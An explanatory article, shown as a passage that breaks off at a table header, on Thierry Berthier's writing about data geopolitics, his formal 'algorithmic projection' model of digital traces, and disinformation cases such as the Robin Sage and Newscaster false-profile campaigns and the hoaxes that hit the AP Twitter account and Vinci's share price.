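# Thierry Berthier on cyber conflict, algorithmic projections and information manipulation

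## Berthier's background and his view of data as power

Thierry Berthier is a French mathematician who writes about cyber defence, especially the use of false data as a weapon. He lectures in mathematics at the University of Limoges. According to London Speaker Bureau's agency profile, *Thierry Berthier*, his doctorate was in cryptography and number theory. His later work describes people and organisations by the data that algorithms record about them, and *Des traces numériques aux projections algorithmiques* (Berthier, 2018) formally defines this idea as "algorithmic projection".

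Alongside his Limoges post, Berthier has done research with the chair of cyber defence and cybersecurity at Saint-Cyr, the French army's officer academy. In *Cyber security*, a University of Limoges interview, he explains that the chair studies the technical, legal and geopolitical aspects of an attack, as well as the psychology of the attackers. In his own part of the work, he studies how people spread false data and how software might detect it, which is also the subject of his Aletheion project.

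He writes for soldiers and the general public as well as for academics. The contributors' notes in Réalités Industrielles' *L'Union numérique européenne* (2016), a special issue of a French public-policy journal, list him as co-founder of the strategy site EchoRadar, author of the blog Cyberland and a member of the Comité d'études de Défense nationale, a French defence-studies body. He has also advised France Inter, France Culture and *Le Monde* on cybersecurity. Polytechnique Insights' *Thierry Berthier* describes his more recent work, which includes leading the security, AI and robotics group at the association Hub France IA, serving as scientific director of Drones4Sec, a European federation for security drones, and researching battlefield robots.

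### What cyber conflict covers

Cyber conflict is rivalry that states, groups or firms carry on through computer systems and the data they hold. Much of it stays short of war. Marie-Gabrielle Bertran, who studies Russian cyber strategy at the École normale supérieure in Paris, writes in CIENS's *Cyber makes it possible to enter into conflict* that a state can use cyber means to enter a conflict while staying below the threshold of war.

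In the University of Limoges interview, Berthier argues that cyber conflict is no longer limited to technologically advanced states, citing the Syrian war, in which every side came under cyberattack from 2011. He also counts activists, terrorist groups and mercenary hackers among the participants. Behind any attack he looks for a group of people with resources and a motive, which may be as ordinary as money or a grudge against a company director.

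Some of these attackers target machines, and others target what people believe. The French security review Le Rubicon quotes a definition of a cyberattack that requires harm to one or more computer systems. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, meets that definition, but a forged press release does not, because the computers involved keep working and the damage begins when a reader believes the text. Berthier studies both kinds of attack, though his research on false data mostly concerns attacks on belief. Le Rubicon reports that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, learned of 1,361 security incidents in 2025, up 64% from 831 in 2022, but such a count presumably misses most successful deceptions.

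In practice, one operation often does both. Danet, in *L'enjeu des données pour la cyberdéfense* (2022), separates the "container" (the information systems) from the content (the data inside). The hackers who broke into Sony in 2014 and the US Democratic Party in 2016 had to get through the container to reach the emails they wanted, and publishing those emails embarrassed the victims. An intrusion into a machine thus became an attack on public opinion. Boyer (2025), a French colonel, also connects the two, arguing that disinformation has a material base of techniques and infrastructure, and that anyone who wants to act against it must first understand the algorithms behind the social platforms' business model.

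### Who holds the data

Berthier set out the political side of his thinking in *Toward a geopolitics of data* (Berthier and Kempf, 2016), written with Olivier Kempf, a political scientist at IRIS, a French institute for international relations. The paper starts with the market value of internet companies. In May 2015 the fifteen largest listed ones were worth about $2.4 trillion combined, as much as France's yearly output. Twenty years earlier the top fifteen had been worth $16.75 billion. Eleven of the 2015 companies were American, four were Chinese, and none was European.

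They argue that data give power to whoever can collect and use them, and that the scarce skill is processing data rather than storing them. Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple had gone furthest in this, because consumer profiles are worth money to advertisers. Intelligence agencies such as the American NSA and the French DGSE used the same techniques, but governments could get the data only indirectly, through technical espionage or intrusions against particular targets. Their main thesis is therefore that private firms control data, that states mostly do not, and that the two kinds of power have begun to conflict.

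Berthier and Kempf's example of a collision is the dispute between Apple and the FBI. One of the terrorists who attacked San Bernardino, California, in December 2015 had used an iPhone. The FBI wanted its contents, but they were encrypted, and Apple refused to help. The company said that customers relied on the absolute confidentiality of their messages and that the job would tie up many engineers. Berthier and Kempf think Apple's main reason was that it did not want to set a precedent, and they add that the refusal was clever marketing. The other big American internet firms took Apple's side. The FBI then turned to professional hackers, who broke into the phone.

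The San Bernardino case is mixed evidence for the thesis. A powerful state failed to get a company's cooperation in a terrorism case, which is striking. But Apple did not hold the data in a usable form. It had built the phone's encryption and did not want to break it, and the FBI got in anyway. The case shows that encryption makes it expensive to get into each phone, which falls well short of showing that firms rather than states hold the mass of data. The market figures and the profiling business are better evidence for that larger claim.

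In the article, Berthier and Kempf blame France's poor record on its tendency to answer every question about data and power with a grand state project, a habit they trace to Louis XIV's minister Colbert. Minitel, the French online network of the 1980s, made the country one of the most connected in the world, but died partly because its owners would neither let the technology evolve nor open its source code. A state-backed "sovereign cloud" sank in what they call "technocratic quicksands", and the search engine Qwant struggled to find users. They conclude that power over data has to be economic before it can be political, and that people must want to use the product. The European Union, they add, had 450 million prosperous and connected inhabitants and should have produced large operators of its own, but had not.

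### Five capacities, and no scale

How would anyone know whether a country was catching up? Berthier and Kempf propose to judge a nation's "digital data power" by five capacities.

| Capacity | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Data infrastructure | Data centres relative to population, their maximum yearly storage and processing, and their energy use; number and ranking of supercomputers; volume of data that telephone, internet and network operators process |
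| Data processing | A secure national cloud and a national search engine, existing or in development; laboratories and research chairs; patents and doctoral theses; companies that win international prizes; start-ups that the American giants buy; partnerships with those giants |
| Attractiveness to the large global firms | Their research, data and training centres in the country; research partnerships; start-ups they buy; stakes they take in national programmes; how well local law and taxes suit them; what they think of government policy |
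| Training of data scientists | Spread, reputation and selectivity of degree programmes; partnerships with firms; companies that students found |
| Political priority | Government measures for the sector; share of GDP that goes into research and development on data |

This is a checklist. Some entries are counts, some are yes-or-no questions, and others are judgements, such as the reputation of a degree or a foreign firm's opinion of a ministry, which two honest assessors could score quite differently. Berthier and Kempf give no weights or formula for combining the entries, and they do not score any country. They write that a quantitative version would first need formal numerical indicators. They also concede that political priority is the hardest capacity to evaluate, since it shifts with each government, although it strongly affects the other four. A simple sum would therefore count a generous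 research budget twice, once as political priority and again through the laboratories it paid for.

A deeper difficulty is that for some indicators it isn't clear whether an increase is good or bad. When Google buys a French start-up, France gains under both data processing and attractiveness. But the purchase also puts a French company under American control, and processing capacity is also supposed to reflect how much a nation depends on foreign installations. The French original of the article, Berthier and Kempf's *Vers une géopolitique de la donnée* (2016), includes a photograph of Google opening its second data centre at Baudour in Belgium. Belgium presumably scores well for that building. But if private firms hold the power over data, as the first half of the article maintains, the power in Baudour is mostly Google's. A country's score could rise while its government's control over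 data shrank. To turn the checklist into a measure, somebody would have to decide whether "a nation's power" means the state's power, the power of companies headquartered there, or simply activity on its soil.

### How the article has aged

Berthier and Kempf counted 1.01 billion sensors and connected devices in 2013 and thought it very likely that there would be nearly one hundred billion by 2020, which would have required the total to almost double every year. Industry estimates for 2020 are nearer ten or twenty billion, depending on whether phones and computers count as objects, so the forecast was too high by a factor of roughly five to ten. The error matters little to their case for data as a source of power, which depends on a large increase, and there was one.

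The claim about regulation is a more serious mistake. Berthier and Kempf wrote that there were "practically no public regulations" on data, and they use the same words in French, so this is not a translation error. The claim was already untrue of personal data in Europe when the article appeared. The EU had had a directive on the subject since October 1995, and in April 2016 it adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to replace it. About twenty pages later in the same issue of Réalités Industrielles, the law professor Catherine Barreau explains that the new regulation applies to companies outside the EU if they process data on EU residents, and that fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover. Berthier and Kempf do mention, in half a sentence, a text protecting users' data that accompanied a recent European Parliament vote on air-passenger records. That text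 is probably the GDPR.

Berthier and Kempf could have defended a weaker claim, that public rules had not yet moved control away from the firms. A state that regulates what firms do with data still doesn't hold the data, and Barreau herself doubts that users' consent means much in practice and thinks the GDPR leaves the problems of big data unanswered.

States have also pushed back more strongly than the article suggests. In *The geopolitics behind data, the data behind geopolitics*, Cattaruzza (2020) describes a law that the Duma passed in 2014 and the Russian authorities enforced from 2016. It requires digital firms of any nationality to store data about Russian citizens in Russia. China planned major investments in the digital capacities of Asia, the Middle East, the Balkans and Africa, partly to install its own firms there. Cattaruzza sees the United States losing some of its dominance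 to regional powers, though he agrees that private companies have gained a lasting place in international affairs.

The 2016 diagnosis of Europe has held up well. A later report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, still called the dominance of foreign digital giants a direct geopolitical challenge for the EU. In 2022 Danet found that American companies largely controlled the collection and processing of data, with Amazon and Microsoft storing it and Palantir analysing it.

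### Danet's narrower enemy

Didier Danet, a lecturer at the University of Rennes 1, shares much of Berthier's view but is warier of alarm. In his work on how strategists construct the figure of the "cyber enemy", he mainly criticises the American Richard Clarke, whose book *Cyber War* describes an enemy that is anonymous, cheap to equip and able to wreck a great power in minutes. Danet objects that nobody speaks of a "land enemy" or a "sea enemy". He defines an enemy by its political project and its credible will to use force for it, whatever the instrument. Criminals who hack for money are therefore not enemies but a matter for the police.

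Danet also thinks the threat of cyberattack is exaggerated. Stuxnet took teams of specialists months of work and required detailed knowledge of the Iranian plant, which very few countries could have managed. The 2007 attacks on Estonia, then the standard example of a cyberattack on a country, kept people from accessing their bank balances and some public services for a few hours. He doesn't expect attackers to stay anonymous, because computer forensics is improving. He is more worried that a government will blame an attack on a state it already wants to strike.

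Berthier disagrees with Danet here. He told the University of Limoges that activists and terrorists can easily buy highly offensive programs on the dark web, and the mercenary hackers he describes blur the line between crime and war that Danet wants to keep. The two disagree less than it seems, because they have different weapons in mind. Danet's argument about cost is based on industrial sabotage and doesn't show that false announcements are expensive. Berthier also expected artificial intelligence to make attacks steadily more powerful and perhaps automatic. If so, sabotage would also become cheaper, and Danet's argument would be less reassuring.

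Danet agrees with Berthier that states have little control over the production and circulation of data, but he puts more of the responsibility on ordinary behaviour. Homeowners, for example, choose to fit doorbells that film the street day and night and send the pictures to a company's servers. In early 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, located secret military bases in Afghanistan, Syria and Niger from the freely available records of Strava, an app for logging exercise. Soldiers had exposed the bases by running with connected watches on, without any company having refused a government anything.

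Berthier and Kempf's remedy is large European operators and closer cooperation between member states. Danet wants institutions to guard the data they already hold, and he wants training for soldiers and their families because he thinks a ban on social media would be intolerable and useless. He questions open-data policies, which hand public data to powerful foreign firms, and he counts reliance on American providers as a risk, whereas the 2016 checklist treats partnerships with them as an advantage. He also worries about the theft of personal records, such as those hackers took from the US government's personnel office in 2014 and 2015. Using artificial intelligence to influence the decisions of a particular official or special-forces unit requires large amounts of personal data about them.

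## How algorithmic projections describe a person

Berthier and Kempf report that in 2015 people produced 200 million emails and 15 million text messages every minute, and Google processed more than 24 petabytes of data a day. Nobody can learn much about one person from these totals. Berthier's 2018 book starts with the data that one person leaves on one machine. He co-wrote the English edition, *From Digital Traces to Algorithmic Projections* (Berthier and Teboul, 2018), with Bruno Teboul, who had co-edited *La donnée n'est pas donnée* (Davadie, Kempf and Teboul, 2016), a conference volume on strategy and big data.

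### From traces to projections

Berthier defines a digital trace as a set of binary words (finite strings of 0s and 1s) that form a file on a system after an interaction with a human user, whether or not the user chose that interaction. When a program runs on an input, it returns an output and may also generate collateral data such as logs and metadata. The trace includes only the output and collateral data that the system stores.

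Most interactions leave a trace. Berthier's examples include motorway toll badges, bus passes, employee time-clock badges, medical files and airline passenger records. He writes that three records of a phone's contact with the network are enough to identify its user with more than 95% certainty. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues similarly found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users. But singling someone out is weaker than identifying them, because it shows only that one person in the database was at those places at those times, not who that person was.

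This is the weakness Berthier sees in the whole concept of a trace. A string of bits on a disk doesn't contain its own history. He lists five things that an investigator cannot read off it:

- which system first produced it
- which algorithm produced it on that system
- which individual was behind it
- how anyone could certify that origin
- which digital identity it belongs to

Berthier uses "digital identity" to mean the sum of a person's traces. He describes an earlier typology by the sociologist Dominique Cardon, which sorts digital identities by how people want others to see them. Cardon's "lighthouse" users, for example, show everything to gain as many connections as possible, while "magic lantern" users hide behind an avatar. This typology works for social networks but not for toll records, which have no audience. Berthier classifies data by what the machine did, so his classification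 applies to toll gates as well as dating profiles.

His replacement for the trace is the algorithmic projection, which has the person, the system and the algorithm built into it. The symbols below are a simplified notation, not Berthier's own. For a person *p*, a system *S*, an algorithm *A* and a time *t*, let

P(*p*, *S*, *A*, *t*) = the data that *S* stores because *A* ran on it at time *t* in an interaction with *p*.

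Keeping the person and the system fixed, and taking the union over every algorithm and every time, gives the person's S-projection:

P(*p*, *S*) = ⋃ P(*p*, *S*, *A*, *t*), over all *A* and *t*.

The union of the S-projections over all systems is the global algorithmic projection:

P(*p*) = ⋃ P(*p*, *S*), over all *S*.

### One day on three systems

Claire, an invented commuter, sends an email before work, drives to another city on a toll motorway and posts a photograph in the evening.

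| System | Algorithm and time | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server (M) | send, 08:10 | {e1, e2}: the message; a log with her network address |
| Mail server (M) | search, 12:30 | {e3}: a log of her search through old messages |
| Motorway toll (T) | entry, 08:40 | {g1}: badge number, gate and time |
| Motorway toll (T) | exit, 09:25 | {g2, g3}: badge number, gate and time; the charge |
| Social network (N) | publish, 20:00 | {n1, n2, n3}: the photograph; its caption; the posting time shown beside it |
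| Social network (N) | choose advertisement, 20:01 | {n4}: a record of the advertisement she saw |

Her S-projections for the day are:

- P(Claire, M) = {e1, e2, e3}
- P(Claire, T) = {g1, g2, g3}
- P(Claire, N) = {n1, n2, n3, n4}

The union of these sets has ten elements and is the part of her global projection that dates from this day. Her complete global projection would cover every system she has ever dealt with.

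None of the three companies holds all ten elements. A firm that ran a mail service, a map and an advertising network would come much closer. This is one way to restate Berthier and Kempf's argument about who has power over data: the large platforms hold very large S-projections of very many people.

Combining the sets also reveals more than each contains alone. Suppose the photograph shows a hotel restaurant. The toll company has no record of a return journey, so anyone who saw both could guess that Claire's house was empty that night. Berthier makes the general point that cross-referencing often yields new information about a person. He adds that people underestimate how much their traces reveal because they only see them locally.

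It isn't clear, though, whether the guess about the house is part of Claire's global projection. Suppose a data broker buys the records and computes the guess on its own machine. Claire never interacted with that machine, so the definition above excludes the guess, unless "undergoing" an interaction covers any processing of her data by anyone. The same problem arises with what other people publish about someone. Berthier counts this as a source of the person's digital identity, but a friend's post about Claire comes from the friend's interaction with the network. The gap matters because an advertiser or an intelligence service often wants the inference more than the raw record.

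The unions also have a smaller technical problem, because an ordinary union of sets does not record which set each element came from. If Claire had emailed the photograph as well as posting it, the same string of bits would appear in the union only once, with nothing to show which system had stored it. To preserve the origin, each element has to be a full record, such as (photograph, Claire, N, publish, 20:00), instead of the bare string.

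### Access, choice and volume

Berthier divides projections in two ways, with an "accessibility partition" and a "free will partition". Berthier and Teboul distinguish voluntary projections from "systemic" ones, which a person undergoes and which include metadata, and they divide both kinds into open (public) and closed. If Claire's account on the social network is public, her ten elements fall out like this:

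| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | n1, n2 | e1 |
| Systemic | n3 | e2, e3, g1, g2, g3, n4 |

Claire deliberately produced only three of the ten elements, and strangers can see only three. An attacker imitating her would start with the top left cell. An investigator would probably learn more from the bottom right cell, which is harder for Claire or an impostor to control.

A mathematical partition puts every element in exactly one cell, but the accessibility of real data can change. The emails that hackers took from the US Democratic Party in 2016 were closed until somebody published them. Classifying data by accessibility therefore requires specifying a date, and arguably also a viewer, since Claire's colleague can read e1 but her neighbour cannot.

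It is harder to decide whether a person produced data voluntarily. People type their search queries on purpose, yet Berthier mentions the recording of queries, along with network addresses and cookies, when he discusses involuntary traces. The toll example raises the same difficulty. Claire ordered the badge so that the company would charge her automatically, so in a sense she wanted g3, but she may never have thought about g1 and g2. A workable rule would be to call a piece of data voluntary if the person meant to produce that particular piece, although only Claire knows which pieces she meant to produce.

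The book also gives three measures of a projection's size: raw volume, "K-volume" and mean compressed volume. Raw volume is presumably the number of bits. The K almost certainly stands for Andrei Kolmogorov, whom Berthier names with Alan Turing as a founder of modern computing. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If Claire passed four toll gates a day for 220 days, and each passage produced a 100-byte record, the raw volume would be 88,000 bytes. But a short rule about when she drives to work and back, plus small variations, would account for most of the data, so the shortest program would be far smaller. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, which is probably why there is a third measure. Anyone can run ordinary compression software to get an upper limit on the complexity (give or take a fixed constant).

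Compression measures how repetitive a person's data are, which helps show how predictable she is but not how much the data could hurt her. A medical test result may take up one bit, while a dull holiday video takes up billions. Berthier is therefore right to treat the value of data separately from its volume.

### Places and consent

*Connected Objects, a Location's Ubiquity Level and the User's Algorithmic Consent* (Teboul and Berthier, 2018), a chapter of the English edition, extends the formalism to sensors and connected devices. Berthier presents the level of ubiquity and algorithmic consent as new concepts that projections make it possible to define.

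The level of ubiquity is a property of a place and presumably measures how readily the systems there produce projections of whoever is present. One could, for example, count the systems that would store something about a person who stood there for ten minutes. At a motorway toll these might be several cameras, the badge reader and the phone network, while on a forest path there might be only the person's own phone. The book's main case is Songdo, a planned district of Incheon in South Korea, which Berthier calls the first ubiquitous city.

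Algorithmic consent is presumably the degree to which a person accepts that algorithms collect data about her. That would make it different from consent under the GDPR, which a person gives to a particular organisation for a particular purpose. A resident of Songdo could object to a camera at a crossing and still have no practical way to cross the road without producing a projection. Her continuing to live there would count as consent if consent is measured by behaviour, but not if it is measured by what she wants. Berthier follows his definition of consent with a discussion of how smart cities prosper and develop, which suggests that he is at least partly interested in consent as something a city needs from its residents, and not only as a protection for them.

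Berthier calls both quantities "invariants", but "indicators" would be a safer word. In mathematics, an invariant stays the same under a specified set of changes, and neither quantity obviously does. A place becomes more ubiquitous when somebody installs a camera there, and the other quantity can change when people change their minds.

The same chapter of the French book describes a loop in which data feed a prediction, the prediction leads to an action, and the action presumably generates new data. If the toll company forecasts a jam at 08:40 and raises the price, Claire may leave earlier, and the company will have partly shaped her next record. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Berthier's introduction that traces faithfully reflect our activities. Martire (2026), a sociologist in Rome, takes the more cautious view that a trace's meaning lies in the interaction between the person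 who leaves it and the design of the algorithm that records it. Since algorithms react to users, and users who know about the algorithms adjust their behaviour, he thinks the search for "genuine" traces is counterproductive and that researchers should treat strategically altered traces as clues in their own right.

Martire has the stronger argument. The formalism still works, because the algorithm, *A*, is one of its terms. A photograph that Claire chose because a ranking algorithm would rank it highly is still her projection under that algorithm. But the assumption that the projection resembles her has to be dropped. Berthier should be especially willing to drop it, since so much of his work is about fabricated data.

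### What projections add to metadata

Much of this information already exists in ordinary records. An email's headers usually give the sender's address, the servers it passed through and the time, and sometimes the program that sent it. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for recording where data come from. It links an "entity", such as a file, to the "activity" that generated it and the "agent" responsible. These three closely match the data, algorithm and individual in Berthier's projections. PROV can also record that one file derives from another, so it can represent the broker's guess about Claire's house more easily than a projection can, by listing the toll record and the photograph as sources of the broker's file.

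The main difference is that provenance records start from a file and work back to its source, whereas Berthier starts from a person and gathers everything she has produced, on systems whose owners may never exchange data. The global projection is well defined even though nobody holds all of it, so one can ask how much of it a given company, state or attacker holds. This is a useful way to look at a target when studying espionage or impersonation.

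Scholars outside Berthier's circle do not appear to have adopted the formalism or published criticism of it. One likely reason is that computer scientists already had provenance models and sociologists were content with the word "trace".

### Attribution, solved or assumed

Berthier writes that the projective representation answers the five questions that a bare trace leaves open. He also writes that it gives a trace its origin "declaratively", which undercuts the first claim. Someone who writes P(Claire, N, publish, 20:00) is stating the person, the system, the algorithm and the time, and has to get them from other evidence. The notation has no place at all for the answer to the question of certification.

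Berthier's word for attribution, *relèvement*, is also the French mathematical term for a lift, which runs a projection backwards. In a projection, a person, a system, an algorithm and a time determine some data. Attribution tries to recover the person from that data, which only works if nobody else could have produced it, and often somebody else could. A thief with Claire's password who publishes the same photograph at 20:00 may leave exactly the same n1, n2 and n3, in which case studying those three elements can't distinguish the thief from Claire.

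The toll is an even plainer example, and it involves no crime. The gate detects only Claire's badge. If her brother had borrowed the car, the company would still file g1, g2 and g3 under her name, although by definition they would belong to his projection. The data that Claire's interactions produced can therefore differ from the data that a system has filed under "Claire". This happens whenever somebody else uses her account, or she uses a pseudonym or another person's car. Attribution means finding these differences, and the formalism gives no method for doing so.

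Berthier acknowledges that attributing a trace often requires data the trace doesn't contain, and he calls attribution a complex problem. A fair reading is that he has stated the problem precisely, but that the claim to have answered the five questions is too strong. This distinction matters in practice because, in a conflict between states, declaring a trace's origin can amount to an accusation. In these terms, Danet worries that a government will first fill in the person slot with whoever is convenient to blame and look for evidence afterwards.

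The additional data are themselves traces, so the same five questions apply to them. The network address in a log might point to Claire's home, but an intruder could have routed the connection through her computer. Investigators can't escape this regress, but they can make deception harder by comparing records from different systems. Forging a mail log, a toll record and a phone record that all agree, on systems that belong to different companies, is much harder than forging a single log. The global projection does help here, because it directs attention to whether a person's data fit together across systems. It also shows an attacker what data a convincing false person would need.

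## False profiles, false announcements and fraudulent orders

Most of the deceptions that Berthier studies lead a system or its users to attribute one person's projection to another person, real or invented. A fictitious data architecture is a coherent set of such data that an attacker builds to deceive a particular target. One example is a group of false profiles that corroborate one another.

### Borrowed identities

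Some attackers take the name of a real person or company. Berthier separates three cases, which Claire, the invented commuter, can illustrate:

- an attacker gets hold of Claire's password and posts from her own account on the social network
- an attacker opens a second account on the same network under her name, perhaps with her photograph
- an attacker uses her name on a different system, such as a mail server, where she may have no account at all

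Different checks work in each case. When the attacker is inside Claire's account, the sender's address is correct, so readers can only judge whether the message is plausible and see whether anyone else confirms it. When a fake Claire account is on the same network as the real one, her friends and the company that runs the network can compare the two. When the impostor uses another system, the address is wrong, but only readers who know the right address and check it will notice.

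### Invented people

An attacker can also invent a person. At the end of 2009 the American security consultant Thomas Ryan created profiles on Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter for "Robin Sage", supposedly a 25-year-old cyber threat analyst with the US Navy. Within 28 days the profiles had about 300 contacts, many of them in the armed forces, intelligence agencies and defence companies. Ryan told the Black Hat security conference in 2010 that people had offered Sage jobs and asked her to review papers, and that a soldier in Afghanistan had shared photographs whose metadata revealed his location.

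The profile was careless. Sage claimed ten years' experience at the age of 25, and she shared her name with a US Army special forces exercise. A few contacts checked her story and realized it was false, but they had no obvious place to warn the others. Ryan ran no comparison profile, so the experiment can't show how much the photograph of a young woman contributed. Accepting a contact request is also much less serious than handing over a secret.

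Newscaster was a real espionage campaign that worked on the same principle. The American threat-intelligence company iSIGHT Partners exposed it in May 2014 and traced it to Iran. Since at least 2011 the operators had run more than a dozen false profiles, using several of them to pose as journalists at NewsOnAir, a news site they had invented. Through these profiles they connected with over 2,000 people, including American military officers, diplomats, congressional staff and defence contractors. After months of harmless contact, they sent some of these people links to false login pages that collected their passwords. iSIGHT could not establish what the operators had stolen.

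In his account of Newscaster, Berthier emphasises trust built through duration and coherence, and he treats keeping a group of false profiles coherent as a problem of complexity. Among *n* profiles there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might contradict each other, so three profiles make 3 pairs and fourteen make 91. Each new post also has to agree with everything the group has already published. An attacker could avoid this work by leaving the profiles unconnected, but then the profiles couldn't vouch for one another. The Newscaster operators saved effort by filling their site with articles copied from real news organisations. A language model can now do much of the work of keeping profiles consistent, so the difficulty protects targets less than it did in 2014.

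A coherent deception also leaves patterns that investigators can use. iSIGHT based its attribution partly on the operators' working hours, which matched a Tehran working week. Someone could fake that pattern, but they would have to keep those hours for three years.

False professional profiles are still used. IRIS (2025) describes a May 2024 campaign against European Parliament assistants, in which attackers used well-made LinkedIn profiles to offer flattering job opportunities and eventually send booby-trapped documents. In November 2025, the British security service MI5 warned members of Parliament about two LinkedIn recruiter profiles that it tied to Chinese intelligence. China rejected the accusation.

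A larger case became public in June 2025, when the US Department of Justice announced charges and searches over North Koreans who had obtained remote computing jobs under false identities. According to the department, one group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. The scheme combines Berthier's impersonation from another system with an invented career. It also solves the coherence problem, because many of these workers did the job and their work records were genuine apart from the name.

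### The 136-billion-dollar tweet

On 23 April 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, falsely announced explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. They had used a stolen password to take over the agency's account.

*Cyber-Communication malveillante à « très hautes fréquences »* (Laurier, Wolf and Pons, 2018), a study for the École de guerre économique in Paris, reproduces a detailed account of what followed. The tweet went out at 13:07:50. Between 13:08 and 13:10 the Dow Jones index lost 147 points, equivalent to 136 billion dollars of market value according to the account.

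Berthier uses the tweet to explain what a piece of data is worth. He separates the value that comes from interpreting data at a given moment from the value of their impact and from their sale price, which he illustrates with Microsoft's legal sale of customer data to the FBI. He defines the value at a given moment relative to an algorithm, and the initial value relative to a context. In a simplified notation, which is not his own, the value of a piece of data *d* is

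V(*d*, *A*, *C*, *t*),

where *A* is the algorithm that reads it, *C* the context and *t* the time.

For the AP tweet, *d* is one short sentence. It triggers sales when *A* is a trading program that scans the news, *C* is the official account of a trusted agency eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing, and *t* is 13:08. If *A* is a program that archives tweets, nothing happens. The same sentence would also have had no effect coming from an unknown account with twelve followers, and by 13:20, after AP had denied the story, it was worthless to a trader. The bits are identical in every case, so the example is good support for Berthier's view that data have no value in isolation.

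The phrase "a 136-billion-dollar tweet" greatly overstates the damage. The figure comes from multiplying the fall in price by every share in the index (news reports at the time gave it for the S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow), and most of those shares did not change hands during the fall. It measures how strongly the market reacted for about two minutes. Prices recovered within minutes, and the Dow finished the day about 1% higher, rather than the 1.5% in the account that Laurier and colleagues reproduce. Investors who kept their shares throughout lost nothing. People who sold at the bottom did lose money, roughly as much as the people who bought from them gained.

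### Vinci, minute by minute

On 22 November 2016, several news agencies received a fake press release in the name of Vinci, a large French construction company. It announced that an internal audit had found more than 3.5 billion euros of irregular accounting transfers and that the company had dismissed its finance director. The sender's address ended in vinci.group, but Vinci's real site is vinci.com. According to Laurier and colleagues, somebody had rented the false domain name two weeks earlier for 22.50 euros.

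The most exact record is *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), a ruling by the sanctions committee of the French market regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF). The times for the trading halt and the third forgery come from Vinci's chronology, which Laurier and colleagues reprint.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | Bloomberg's Paris office receives the false release |
| 16:06:04 to 16:07 | Two Bloomberg journalists publish ten headlines from it |
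| 16:08 | A colleague who used to cover Vinci warns them of a similar forgery in 2014; he notices the wrong domain name |
| 16:10 | Bloomberg reaches a Vinci spokesman, who denies everything |
| 16:14:07 to 16:16:32 | Bloomberg deletes the headlines and publishes five corrections |
| 16:15 | Trading in the share stops |
| 16:19 | Trading resumes and the price climbs |
| 16:27 | A second forged release, posing as Vinci's denial, arrives |
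| 17:02 | Vinci circulates its real written denial |
| 17:35 | A third forgery claims responsibility |

The share fell 18.28% in the eight minutes after the first headlines. It recovered most of the loss but still closed 3.78% down, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris in its *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (2021).

Laurier and colleagues write that Vinci lost about 7 billion euros of market value in seven minutes. The AMF estimated that investors who sold because of the false news lost 6.5 million euros, about a thousandth as much. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for the AP tweet, but if it did, sellers would have lost roughly 130 million dollars.

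Investigators never identified the forgers behind the Vinci hoax, so the criminal inquiry ended without charges. The day after the hoax, the AMF had promised in *Les suites du grave dysfonctionnement de marché relatif au titre Vinci* (2016) to check who might have profited. Laurier and colleagues suggest, as one hypothesis, that the forgers bought shares during the fall and sold them in the rebound. Berthier goes further in his *ALETHEION* slides and lists the motive as economic, specifically speculation on the share. He may well be right, since buying during the fall would have been profitable, but this motive is inferred from the opportunity, and the same facts would fit an activist who wanted to hurt Vinci.

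### Algorithms or editors

The regulator's committee fined Bloomberg 5 million euros for spreading information that it should have known was false. Its journalists had published the first headline about a minute after a forged 590-word release arrived, without reading it to the end. *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), the ruling in which France's highest civil court upheld the sanction, lists several warning signs in the release. For example, the forgers had used legal phrases typical of English and denied rumours of insolvency about a company that was plainly in good health. The appeal court had already cut the fine to 3 million euros because the committee had given Bloomberg no credit for its quick corrections.

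Bloomberg argued that European market-abuse law punishes journalists only if they profit from false news or mean to mislead the market, and that its staff were themselves victims of a sophisticated deception. The court accepted that they hadn't profited, but held that good faith protects journalists only if they have followed the rules of their profession, which include checking sources.

Bloomberg had software that flagged unfamiliar senders. But only eight of the forty companies in France's main share index had registered addresses, and Vinci wasn't among them, so a genuine Vinci release would have set off the same warning as the forgery. Journalists could also dismiss the warning with one click. The committee therefore refused to let Bloomberg put all the blame on two employees who had ignored it.

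Laurier and colleagues attribute the speed of the crash to automated trading. Programs sell when a stock's price passes a set threshold and buy when the stock looks cheap, which amplifies both the fall and the rebound. This is plausible, though they offer no data on who placed the orders. But the programs had nothing to react to until somebody published the release. Human investors would also have sold after Bloomberg reported a multibillion-euro accounting fraud, though more slowly.

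In the Vinci case, missing editorial checks look like the main cause, and fast trading seems to have amplified the effect. The two are connected, because such news desks exist to serve clients who want headlines within seconds, which is part of the reason the journalists didn't wait.

The AP tweet is different because AP's editors never had a chance to check it, and a reader who examined the sender would have found the real account. Only a second source could have exposed the lie, and a program that trades within seconds doesn't wait for one. In this case the fault lies much more with the algorithms, or with the people who let them trade on a single tweet, and with whatever security lapse let the hackers into the account.

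The recommendations that the AMF (2017) published three months after the Vinci hoax cover both sides. They ask companies to:

- send press releases to professional distributors at the same time as to news agencies
- publish outside trading hours where possible
- watch for lookalike domain names
- keep a denial ready for emergencies

News agencies should check the sender's domain and compare the release with the distributors' version. The AMF also wanted Euronext, which runs the Paris exchange, to change its automatic brake. The brake stopped trading in a major share when its price moved 10%, and it stopped trading in Vinci three times that afternoon, twice as the price fell and once as it rose. The AMF asked for a lower threshold and a minimum length for each halt, so that people would have time to find out what was going on. The AMF's (2019) summary of a later discussion by its scientific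 council gives the same reason for such halts.

In his slides, Berthier argues instead that only an algorithm can respond fast enough to a hoaxcrash, which he says lasts five to seven minutes. The cases he lists give little support for that timing. The durations below come from Laurier and colleagues, except the one for Vinci, which comes from the regulator.

| Target | Date | False data | Duration | Motive, according to Berthier |
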